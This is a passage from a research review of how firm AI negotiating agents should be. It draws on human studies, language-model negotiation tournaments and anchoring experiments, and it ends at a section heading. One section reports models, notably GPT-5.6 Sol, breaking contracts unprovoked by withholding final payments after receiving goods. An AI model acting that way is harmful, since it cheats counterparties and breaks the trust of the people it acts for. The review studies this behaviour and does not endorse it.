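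Pruitt himself used the term more broadly. *Flexibility in Conflict Episodes* (Pruitt 1995) lists six forms of firm flexibility. One is conceding only up to a point. Another is holding firm when one's own interests seem stronger than the other side's and yielding when they seem weaker, which produces high joint gains in lasting relationships. An AI agent dealing with strangers should probably be wary of this second form, since a counterpart that knows the rule can gain by exaggerating its needs.

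### Price against delivery date

Suppose a company buying a machine has to agree with the supplier on a price and a delivery date. Each side gives points to each possible price and date, then scores a deal by adding its points for the two.

| Price | Buyer | Supplier | Delivery | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40 | 0 | 2 weeks | 80 | 0 |
| $105,000 | 30 | 20 | 4 weeks | 60 | 10 |
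| $110,000 | 20 | 40 | 6 weeks | 40 | 20 |
| $115,000 | 10 | 60 | 8 weeks | 20 | 30 |
| $120,000 | 0 | 80 | 10 weeks | 0 | 40 |

If they reach no deal, each side gets 40 points. The buyer cares more about the delivery date, and the supplier cares more about the price. Getting the machine in two weeks instead of ten is worth $40,000 to the buyer but costs the supplier the equivalent of only $10,000.

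If they split the difference on each issue, they agree on $110,000 and six weeks. Each side gets 60 points, a surplus of 20. If they trade one issue for the other, the buyer pays the full $120,000 and gets the machine in two weeks. Each side then gets 80 points, which doubles its surplus.

A buyer can find this trade without seeing the supplier's points. Suppose it aims for 80 points. Three packages give it exactly that:

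- $100,000 and six weeks, which gives the supplier 20 points
- $110,000 and four weeks, which gives the supplier 50
- $120,000 and two weeks, which gives the supplier 80

The buyer can offer all three packages and let the supplier choose. The buyer hasn't lowered its aim, but the supplier does far better with the third package than with the first.

An agent that yields too early may never reach the trade. If both sides will settle for 60 points, five of the 25 possible packages are acceptable to both, and the even split is the worst of the five. If either side proposes it first, the other will accept and the negotiation will end. If both hold out for 80 points, only the trade satisfies them.

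Being firm about the wrong thing is just as damaging. If a buyer insists on $100,000, no deal can benefit the supplier, because even with ten weeks to deliver, the supplier gets only the 40 points it would get without a deal. Aiming too high is also a mistake. If both sides hold out for 90 points, no package satisfies them both, and they lose a deal that would have given each twice what it gets from an impasse.

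Once the two sides have found the trade, they still have to bargain over how to split the gains. The supplier would prefer to charge $120,000 and deliver in four weeks, which would give it 90 points and the buyer 60. A supplier that learns how much the buyer cares about speed might demand those terms. Druckman and Mitchell (1995), in *Flexibility in Negotiation and Mediation*, similarly argue that flexibility can improve the outcome when it is part of joint problem-solving, but can leave at least one side worse off when a party uses it tactically.

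### Experiments with people

In 1975, Pruitt and Steven Lewis published laboratory research on how pairs of negotiators find agreements of this kind. In a 1983 article, Pruitt concluded that negotiators are most likely to find such agreements if they hold to their aspirations while cooperating in the search for a solution. On this view, known as dual concern theory, goodwill isn't enough, because two considerate negotiators who will each settle for 60 points may split the difference instead of looking for such an agreement.

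De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon tested the theory by pooling 28 studies in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000). They compared prosocial negotiators, who cared about both sides' results, with egoistic ones, who cared only about their own. They also sorted the studies by resistance to yielding, or how unwilling the negotiators were to lower their aims. Prosocial negotiators argued less, did more problem-solving and achieved higher joint gains, but only when resistance to yielding was high or unknown, not when it was low.

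This fits the theory well, though the studies with unknown resistance can't show directly that firmness caused the difference. The results also varied with how studies treated pairs that failed to agree, and leaving those pairs out makes firmness look better than it is.

Loewenstein and Brett's three experiments help explain how negotiators with a firm aim find a new solution. MBA students and executives negotiated the sale of a small business whose owners wanted to sail around the world. The buyer couldn't pay as much as the owners needed for the trip. But the owners would need work when they came back and the buyer would need managers, so a job offer could make up the difference.

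In the first experiment, with 111 pairs, the instructions emphasised the trip for half of the sellers and a price of 190,000 euros for the other half. The facts were identical, and only about 50 of the 750 words differed. Sellers who focused on the trip reached a deal that met both sides' interests 61% of the time, compared with 37% for those who focused on the price. Sellers with higher price targets were also more likely to reach such a deal, independently of their instructions. So combining ambition with a focus on interests seems to help.

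In the second experiment, 91% of the 64 pairs reported getting stuck at some point. Of those that responded by discussing their interests or issues other than price, 67% found a deal that met both sides' interests, compared with 14% of the others. Among pairs that kept arguing about the price, conceded on it or changed the payment dates, 4% did. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the pairs chose their own response and described it after they knew the result.

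The third experiment tested whether getting stuck is useful. Half of 111 new pairs had a buyer who could afford the owners' minimum price. Of these pairs, 17% ended in impasse, compared with 35% of the pairs with a poorer buyer. But they were also less likely to reach a deal that met both sides' interests (19%, compared with 35%). Most pairs with the richer buyer agreed on a price and stopped looking. The difference in deals that met both sides' interests was only just statistically significant, but it is consistent with negotiators looking for trades mainly when they can't get what they want more easily.

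A principal may do better to give its delegate an ambitious overall aim than a list of exact demands. In *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020) pooled research on negotiators' goals and found that more difficult goals improved individual results in every type of negotiation, while more specific goals did not.

Adding issues creates more possible trades, but it can also make them harder to find. O'Connor's *When less is more* reports two studies in which people with more issues to settle were less ambitious for themselves and understood their partners' interests less accurately. Software can compare thousands of packages in a second, so in principle an AI agent should cope better.

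### Language models and supply contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this with three models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. One model played a caterer and another a customer. They had up to 50 rounds to agree on the price of each dish, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule, and they could add other clauses. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed unpredictably, food spoiled and some ingredients never arrived, so the models had to work out for themselves what a contract was worth.

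The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts could be expected to leave a party worse off than no deal. These contracts were concentrated in the two most unpredictable settings. Only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average in one of these settings, and seven did in the other. All nine did in the remaining four settings.

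A simple program tended to do better than the models, even in easy settings, and the gap grew with the uncertainty. The program used a time-based concession schedule like those in the tournaments, applied to the value of the entire contract. When it rejected an offer, it changed the terms at random until the contract's value to it was roughly its current target. So at any given moment, it held its overall target fixed and varied the terms. Two copies of the program could find mutually beneficial contracts even in a highly unpredictable setting, without revealing their private information.

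The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many minimum targets and compared the models with the best contracts it found. The models also may have signed losing contracts because they misjudged the terms, rather than because they gave in too easily. But better forecasting can't explain the program's success, because its customer side assumed that every promised dish would arrive and its supplier side relied on average ingredient prices.

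The models made little use of their freedom to invent terms. None of the contracts in the main experiment had a fallback clause, such as one letting the caterer replace a missing dish with another of equal value. Sajja and Zimmermann calculated that contracts with such clauses could have been worth more to the parties and equally reliable. The models included these clauses when prompted, but the contracts became barely more reliable. The models also often passed over a better offer before accepting a worse one, so they took the risk of holding out without gaining from it. Knowing what the other side wants may not fix this, since language models can fail to use that information even when they have it.

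A trade also depends on both sides keeping their word. In a separate test, the models carried out ready-made contracts with a program that complied unless the model broke the contract first. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract unprovoked in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, the three models did so in 16% to 42% of games. Telling the models not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, greatly reduced breaches but also lowered the models' earnings.

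A broken promise can hurt a negotiator more after a trade than after a compromise, because the gains from a trade may depend on that one promise. If the machine arrives after ten weeks, a buyer who paid $120,000 for delivery in two weeks ends up with 0 points, while a buyer who split the difference and paid $110,000 still has 20. An agent that makes such a trade should therefore ask for a penalty for late delivery.

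### Why one number can't describe this

Suppose the buyer opens by asking for the machine at $100,000 in two weeks, which would give it 120 points. An evaluator could give the buyer a single score for firmness based on how far it moved from that demand, but the score would depend on how the evaluator measured the movement.

| How far the buyer moved | If it trades | If it splits the difference |
|---|---|---|
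| On price | 100% | 50% |
| On delivery | 0% | 50% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% |
| In its own points | 33% | 50% |

The buyer that trades looks too quick to give in if judged by price and completely rigid if judged by delivery. Its average on the two is the same as that of the buyer that splits the difference. The last measure does show that the buyer that trades held out for more, but by that measure a buyer that offers only $100,000 and six weeks has also moved by 33%. That offer leaves the supplier worse off than no deal, so a buyer that never varies it will reach an impasse.

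Which concession a negotiator makes can matter as much as its size. Darling and Richardson found in *A Behavioral Simulation Model of Single and Iterative Negotiations* that the rule a negotiator uses to choose concessions can critically affect the outcome. An evaluator therefore needs to record at least how far an agent lowered its overall aim and how many different packages it tried before lowering it.

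## What firm and accommodating language-model negotiators earn

Hüffmeier and colleagues pooled research on people and found that taking a hard line is linked to higher earnings and worse relationships. The earnings finding is better supported, with 135 measured effects compared with only 30 for relationships.

It's less clear whether people gain by being friendly. In experiments summarized by the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), friendly buyers paid more. Researchers posing as iPhone buyers on the classified-ads site Craigslist got larger discounts when their messages were tough and firm. When pairs of people haggled over an antique sugar bowl in a laboratory, warm and friendly buyers paid 15% more on average. But *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites a study by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson in which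 negotiators who deliberately showed positive emotion closed more deals and gained more concessions. In another study it cites, by Barry and Friedman, being agreeable and outgoing was a handicap when people divided a fixed amount, but not when they could trade across issues.

Two large tournaments have since tested language models. One, by Bergemann and colleagues, mostly at Yale, compared different models given the same instructions. The other, by Vaccaro and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used a single model and varied its instructions.

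### Different models, same instructions

In the Yale tournament, each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Every model received the same advice, which included opening aggressively and making progressively smaller concessions, so differences in firmness came from how each model applied it.

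The table covers the 400 listings where a worthwhile deal was possible. "Share" is the average fraction of the surplus that a model got when it reached a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
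| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

o3 got the largest share and closed the most deals in both roles. Bergemann and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a negotiator who wants better terms must accept more failed negotiations.

As a seller, o3 opened high and conceded fast. At its average opening and pace, it would ask for $122, then $77, then $57 for an item that cost it $40. The other models opened at around $80, so o3's second price was about the same as their first. The $122 was probably never realistic. For a used item listed at $100, the researchers set the seller's cost between $30 and $45, and no buyer could pay more than $105. Much of what o3 conceded so quickly was therefore money it had little chance of getting.

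As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, closing 47% of the distance to its limit in each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, at 67%. A buyer that had offered $50 and had a limit of $100 would next offer about $74 at o3's pace and $84 at Flash's.

Flash's fast concessions partly explain why it got the smallest share as a buyer, but they don't explain why it also closed the fewest deals. A buyer that raises its offer quickly should reach an acceptable price sooner. Bergemann and colleagues link the failures to Flash walking away more often, so it may have quit too soon even though it conceded readily on price. As a seller, however, it closed almost as many deals as o3.

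Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to the usual trade-off. As a seller it conceded only 43% of the remaining distance per round, and it closed the fewest deals of any seller. In the factory experiment with human buyers, small concessions also led to more impasses. But DeepSeek-V3, which had the lowest opening price of the five, closed only slightly more deals than Pro, so slow concessions may not be why Pro closed so few.

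The failures cost Pro little, whatever their cause. If failed negotiations count as zero, Pro earned 66.6% of the available surplus as a seller, while GPT-4.1 earned 54.9% despite closing more deals. At its usual share per deal, Pro could have failed in almost a quarter of its negotiations and still matched GPT-4.1.

Most of o3's advantage came at its counterparts' expense. Averaged over both roles, with failed negotiations counted as zero, o3 earned about 60% of the surplus, while the average for all five models was 47%. About 94% of worthwhile deals went through, so closing more could add only a little. Two copies of o3 facing each other can't average more than 50% each, and in those matches the seller took 67.7% of the surplus.

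These results are correlations across only five models, which differ in much more than firmness. A model that is better at working out what a buyer will pay could earn more and close more deals even without a high opening price. The concession measure covers only negotiations that ended in a valid deal, so it leaves out sellers who failed because they conceded too little. When the same researchers trained smaller models on examples that taught them to hold out for better terms, deal rates usually fell, so o3's combination may be hard for other models to copy.

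### Same model, different instructions

The MIT competition avoids one of these problems because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. According to MIT Sloan, the published study (2026) covers more than 180,000 negotiations. In a preliminary round, the agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a chair's price, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent faced every other agent in both roles.

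Another model, GPT-4.5, scored the entrants' instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an interest in the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, and instructions could show it by advising the agent to set a strong opening price or use a good alternative as leverage.

Agents failed to reach a deal much more often than in the Yale tournament. On average, they reached one in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over the job and 63% over the rental. An agent without a deal got nothing in the two price negotiations and 500 points in the two contract negotiations.

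The next table shows how much more or less an agent earned if its instructions scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. It uses the effects Vaccaro and colleagues estimated for a single point.

| Exercise | Average earned | Warmer, all negotiations | Warmer, deals only | More dominant, all negotiations | More dominant, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
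| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | No clear effect | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents earned more in total in all four exercises because they closed more deals, even though they usually got less from each one. In the rental negotiation, a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average, and each side lost about 2,200 points if they failed to reach one. A warm agent that gave up 90 points per deal needed to close about 3 more deals per 100 negotiations to make up for it, and the estimates imply that it closed about 13 more.

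Dominance, which was not simply the opposite of warmth, raised earnings per deal in two exercises and had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a deal in any exercise. An agent could therefore be assertive without losing many deals, provided it was no colder than other agents.

Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. For example, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. This agent was both cold and demanding, and the estimates above suggest that its coldness hurt its results more than its demands did.

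Many entrants seem to have learned the wrong lesson from the preliminary round. After seeing how their first agents had done against the others, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

Warmth itself may not have caused the extra deals. Entrants chose their own wording, and those who wrote about empathy may also have given better advice on other matters. Warm agents asked more questions, for instance, which could have helped them find acceptable terms. Warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations.

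Neither score measures firmness directly. Instructions to open high and come down quickly could score as high on dominance as instructions to open high and never move. The scores are also based on the instructions entrants wrote, which their agents may not have followed.

Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the effects of an agent's personality may also depend on the model. They told each agent to pretend that it knew nothing about negotiation beyond its instructions, and reminded it that it could walk away. A more capable model might tolerate a rude counterpart that was offering good terms, or take more advantage of a friendly one.

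### How models compare with people

Studies that put people and models in the same negotiations have mixed results. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four leading models of the time. It describes each negotiator's offers with an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent. It also introduced two measures of how a negotiator concedes, burstiness for the timing of the concessions and the Concession-Rigidity Index for how rigid the series of offers is.

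Such measures can detect differences that are lost in an average. Suppose two sellers both come down from $100 to $60 over ten rounds. The first drops its price by $4 each round, while the second stays at $100 for nine rounds and then drops to $60. Both concede an average of $4 per round, but a buyer who had to leave after eight rounds would have been offered $68 by the first and $100 by the second.

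The study found that people adapted to the situation and worked out what the other side was doing, while the models tended to take positions at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement regardless of their leverage. In six of the scenarios, one side had more power than the other. An agent that makes the same demand in all six will probably be too soft when its principal has a strong alternative and too firm when the principal's alternative is weak.

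*LLM Rationalis?* also reports that better models did not negotiate better, which is hard to reconcile with some other results. In the Yale tournament, o3's share as a buyer was almost twice Flash's. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a negotiation course at an elite business school and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the school's students, who had just taken a semester of instruction. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. A model can earn as much as a trained person on average and still adapt poorly to changes in leverage.

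*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and a set of statistical programs called Bayesian agents in trading games with more than two players. The Bayesian agents, which revised their estimates of the other players as they saw more of their behaviour, earned the most. They made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. People and language models earned about the same, although the models made more conservative proposals.

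### Why firmness seems to cost deals in some studies and not in others

The success of the Bayesian agents helps explain the disagreement. A rejected proposal does little harm if the negotiator can make another one, and a seller in the Yale tournament had up to ten rounds to correct an opening price that was too high.

The studies also tested different parts of firmness. The factory experiment varied only the size of the seller's concessions, while o3 as a seller combined large concessions with a very high opening price, so o3's high deal rate doesn't conflict with the factory result. Research on human negotiators, however, found that ambitious opening offers led to somewhat fewer deals. Perhaps o3's large concessions kept its counterparts from walking away, or perhaps language models are less likely than people to reject a deal because of a high opening price.

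The tournaments also differed in the tone they allowed. MIT entrants could make their agents behave like anything from a therapist to a bully. The Yale instructions told every model to be professional, so that tournament provides little evidence of how rudeness affects results. The Yale system also kept formal offers separate from messages, which may have made it easier for a model to judge an offer by its price.

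How much a counterpart will put up with also depends on its alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A study of people by Sinaceur and Tiedens, which Vaccaro and Curhan cite, similarly found that expressing anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives.

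To separate these effects, researchers would need to use one model, keep its tone constant and vary only its opening price and pace of concession. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments of this kind for personality, in which researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance at many levels and test every combination against every other. They caution that the warmth and dominance scales may be uneven, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change an agent's behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80.

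Even if firmness had the same effects everywhere, it could raise earnings in one tournament and not in the other, because impasse was so much more common at MIT. Suppose a softer approach prevents half of an agent's impasses but earns it 10% less per deal. An agent that closed 68% of its negotiations, the average for the MIT chair, would now close 84% and earn 11% more overall. An agent that closed 94%, the Yale average, would now close 97% and earn 7% less. A company deciding whether to soften its agent therefore needs to know how many worthwhile deals the agent is losing.

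## Resistance to extreme opening offers

An agent's results also depend on how it responds to the other side's opening offer. o3 did well in the Yale tournament while opening high, and other agents may open just as aggressively in the future. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned through training to start with a very low offer and raise it in steps. In one example, the buyer could spend up to $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. They settled at $30, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

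Extreme opening offers work partly through anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first number they encounter. According to *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), people anchor even on completely arbitrary numbers and often adjust too little away from them.

### Learning from an offer or being pulled by it

A negotiator may have good reason to change its mind after hearing an offer. *First offers*, a review of the research, points out that the opening offer can be the first solid information the recipient gets about the bargaining zone.

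Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's cost is equally likely to be $40 or $60, an average of $50. Sellers with the higher cost always open at $100, while those with the lower cost open at $100 half the time and at $70 otherwise. A buyer who hears $100 should conclude that the higher cost is twice as likely as the lower one and raise its estimate of the cost from $50 to about $53. If it raises the estimate to $58, about $3 of the increase is learning and the other $5 is anchoring. If all sellers opened at $100, the offer would carry no information and the estimate should stay at $50.

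To tell anchoring apart from reasonable learning, an evaluator can draw the opening offer at random, tell the agent so, and keep the counterpart's limit and later behaviour the same. Any effect of the opening offer on the agent's own offers is then anchoring. The agent has to know that the opening offer is random, because otherwise it has good reason to learn from it.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar design for general numerical questions. A model sees the same high or low number, presented either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. The anchoring index for each presentation is

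[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to them. With anchors of $80 and $180, for example, estimates of $100 and $150 give an index of 0.5. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for the reliable source shows whether an anchor's source changes its effect on the model's estimates. A model that can already answer correctly without an anchor can reasonably ignore both kinds.

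*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) built 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, varying the model, the prompt, the size of the anchor and other choices, to show how these choices can lead to different conclusions. Evaluators should therefore settle them before seeing any results.

### How people react

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome. The first offer also strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the recipient thought about the other side's alternatives or reservation price, or about their own target.

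The larger body of research that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled also shows a first-mover advantage, though not an overwhelming one. IMD's *The start of the deal* reports that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations and that anchoring is weaker when there are more issues to settle. Across 53 measured effects, the correlation between the first offer and the agreed terms was 0.62, but a correlation can reflect learning as well as anchoring.

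In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers influenced counteroffers by making people think of information that fitted the number, but caused impasses by making people angry.

*Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended people and led some to walk away. Negotiators with little power were no more offended than powerful ones, but they were the ones who left. If they had little power because their alternatives were poor, they also had the most to lose by leaving. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation, reports Harvard professor Max Bazerman's argument that participants in studies may be keener to reach agreement than real negotiators. Real negotiators may therefore walk away more often than these experiments suggest.

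Walking out is a poor way to resist an extreme offer. It is better to make the counteroffer one would have made anyway, which should be easier for software that doesn't take offence.

### How language models react

Several studies report strong anchoring in language models, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) had copies of the same model haggle over an item that cost the seller between 20 and 40 and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. With prices rescaled so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit, the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

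The rescaling alone can produce such a correlation. If every seller opened at 55 and every deal closed at 50, the opening could not explain any differences in the final price, yet the rescaled opening and closing prices would still rise and fall together as costs and limits changed. This is a concern here because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers tended to open at round numbers such as 50 whatever their costs.

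Opening and final terms can also be correlated because both reflect what a party needs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for example, buyers had either high or low demand. If high-demand buyers both open and settle at larger quantities, opening and final quantities will be correlated even without anchoring.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of 161 items from Craigslist and told some sellers to open above their target price. In a third condition, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. In the table, a score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the highest price the researchers considered acceptable, a limit they did not show the agents.

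| Model on both sides | No instruction | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

Every buyer did worse when the seller opened high, and the warning only partly helped. The sellers were language models too, so some of the loss may have come from sellers holding out for more after opening high.

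Reasoning helped buyers resist high opening offers, mainly when they were warned about the tactic. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points to a high opening without a warning, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, and lost nothing with a warning. OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o without a warning, but when both were warned, o1 lost only 0.20 points and GPT-4o lost 0.32. These are old models, and newer ones may resist better.

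In 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the seller opened high, even though prices were higher. One buyer rented an apartment for $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550 and for $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750, but rated the more expensive negotiation better on process and relationship. A principal therefore can't rely on an agent's own account to find out whether a high opening offer raised the price.

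Other experiments found similar effects. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers generally paid the most when the seller opened at 550, less when the seller opened at 520, and the least when the buyer opened. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that moved first made widely varying opening offers, while the other side's opening offers clustered around the first offer.

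### When knowing the other side doesn't help

Galinsky and Mussweiler's results suggest that an agent could resist an anchor by thinking about the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, shows that language models can understand a counterpart well and still make little use of that understanding. In the study, agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition, with scores from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 for an ideal deal.

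| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The agents understood the information. By the midpoint, informed buyers' reasoning identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

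Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly to how much either side cared about price. The other side's price limits were the same every time, so the opening couldn't have revealed them, but the agents didn't know the limits were fixed. Part of the link may also come from the software, which carried over any term an agent left unchanged, so an opening price could survive simply because nobody revised it.

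Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade concessions. Before each offer, both agents had to write a plan naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. This did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the average distance to the nearest deal that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, a difference within the margin of error. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, but this could be chance, since two batches with the same uninformed set-up had rates of 13% and 5%.

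One exchange shows why the plans didn't help. The buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller then offered accessories in return for a $5,000 one. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's cancelled the buyer's.

Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave broadly similar results. Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070, and the plan again did not clearly improve efficiency. The prompts stressed that making a deal was important, which may have encouraged agents to give way.

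### Taking the first offer that arrives

An agent can also favour the first offer by accepting it before seeing any others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents contacted restaurants and contractors, received proposals and paid. The agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor to respond 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

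This was a preference for whoever answered first, since the leading models showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results. Listing order matters more for weak models. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models booked hotels, and five of them, all small or weak, picked the first-listed option in 88% to 100% of cases. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards early options among AI shoppers.

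Accepting the first proposal harms a customer only if a later one is better. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents accepted poor early proposals. A supplier facing such agents would gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price. A principal could tell its agent to collect proposals until a set time and then compare them in random order.

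### Remedies

Thinking about their own target helped Galinsky and Mussweiler's participants resist extreme opening offers, but giving a language model a target isn't enough. All of the buyers in Takenami and colleagues' experiment had a target price from the start, and high openings still influenced them. The agent also has to use the target to guide its offers. In one negotiation, o1 kept pressing towards its target of $1,530 after the seller opened at $2,850, and paid $1,950. GPT-4o, with the same target and the same opening, paid $2,400. A stricter approach would calculate the target and the first counteroffer in a separate step, before the agent reads the opening, but none of these experiments tested that.

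Outside price data could also help by giving the agent a better basis for its own estimate, though the evidence for language models is indirect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models with low confidence in an answer were susceptible to anchors even when the answer was right.

A third remedy is a concession budget, a cap on how far the agent can move without new evidence. Suppose a buyer opens at $50 and then offers to split the difference. It offers $75 to a seller who opened at $100, and $100 to one who opened at $150. With a budget of $10 per round, it would offer either seller at most $60. The clock-based schedules in the tournaments have the same advantage, because they don't depend on the counterpart's offers. None of these studies directly tests a concession budget against anchoring.

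### When resistance becomes a failure to learn

Resistance to anchors probably has the least downside of any part of firmness. A tighter walk-away point rules out worthwhile deals, and high demands and small concessions can make people angry. An agent that ignores an uninformative opening offer bargains as it would have without that offer. It can stay polite, keep conceding and accept a good final offer. However, it will lose some deals that an anchored agent would have closed by offering too much.

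Ignoring an opening offer is a mistake when the offer carries information. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example values the item at $75 and has one final offer left. If all sellers open at $100, offering $40 earns the buyer $17.50 on average, compared with $15 for offering $60, so the buyer should offer $40 even though half the sellers will refuse. But if the opening is informative, two thirds of the sellers who ask for $100 have a cost of $60. Offering $40 now earns only $11.67 on average, so the buyer should offer $60. A buyer that treats every high opening as a trick will still offer $40 and lose two thirds of these deals.

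A confident agent is more likely to dismiss opening offers that should change its estimate. Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong. An agent with last year's price data might dismiss ten suppliers who have all raised their prices because materials now cost more. Similar openings from independent suppliers should usually change the agent's estimate, though they are weaker evidence if the suppliers' agents all run on one model that tends to open at the same round numbers.

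An agent that never learns would get a perfect score on a test that used only random openings. The openings in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, could help catch this. The counterpart's first offer depends on its reservation value, but the software also randomly varies how harsh the offer is, so the agent can infer something about that value but not the exact figure. An evaluator who used both random and informative openings could check that an agent responds only to the informative ones.

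## Whether a principal can set its agent's firmness

A company that finds its agent too soft will probably start by rewriting the agent's instructions, perhaps telling it to bargain harder or to wait longer before giving way. That helps only if the agent's behaviour changes in the direction the company wants, and by roughly the right amount, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a large set of simulated supply contracts, one number in the prompt strongly affected who got the surplus. But in a real market among employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, telling agents to be aggressive made no measurable difference.

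### Patience as a number in the prompt

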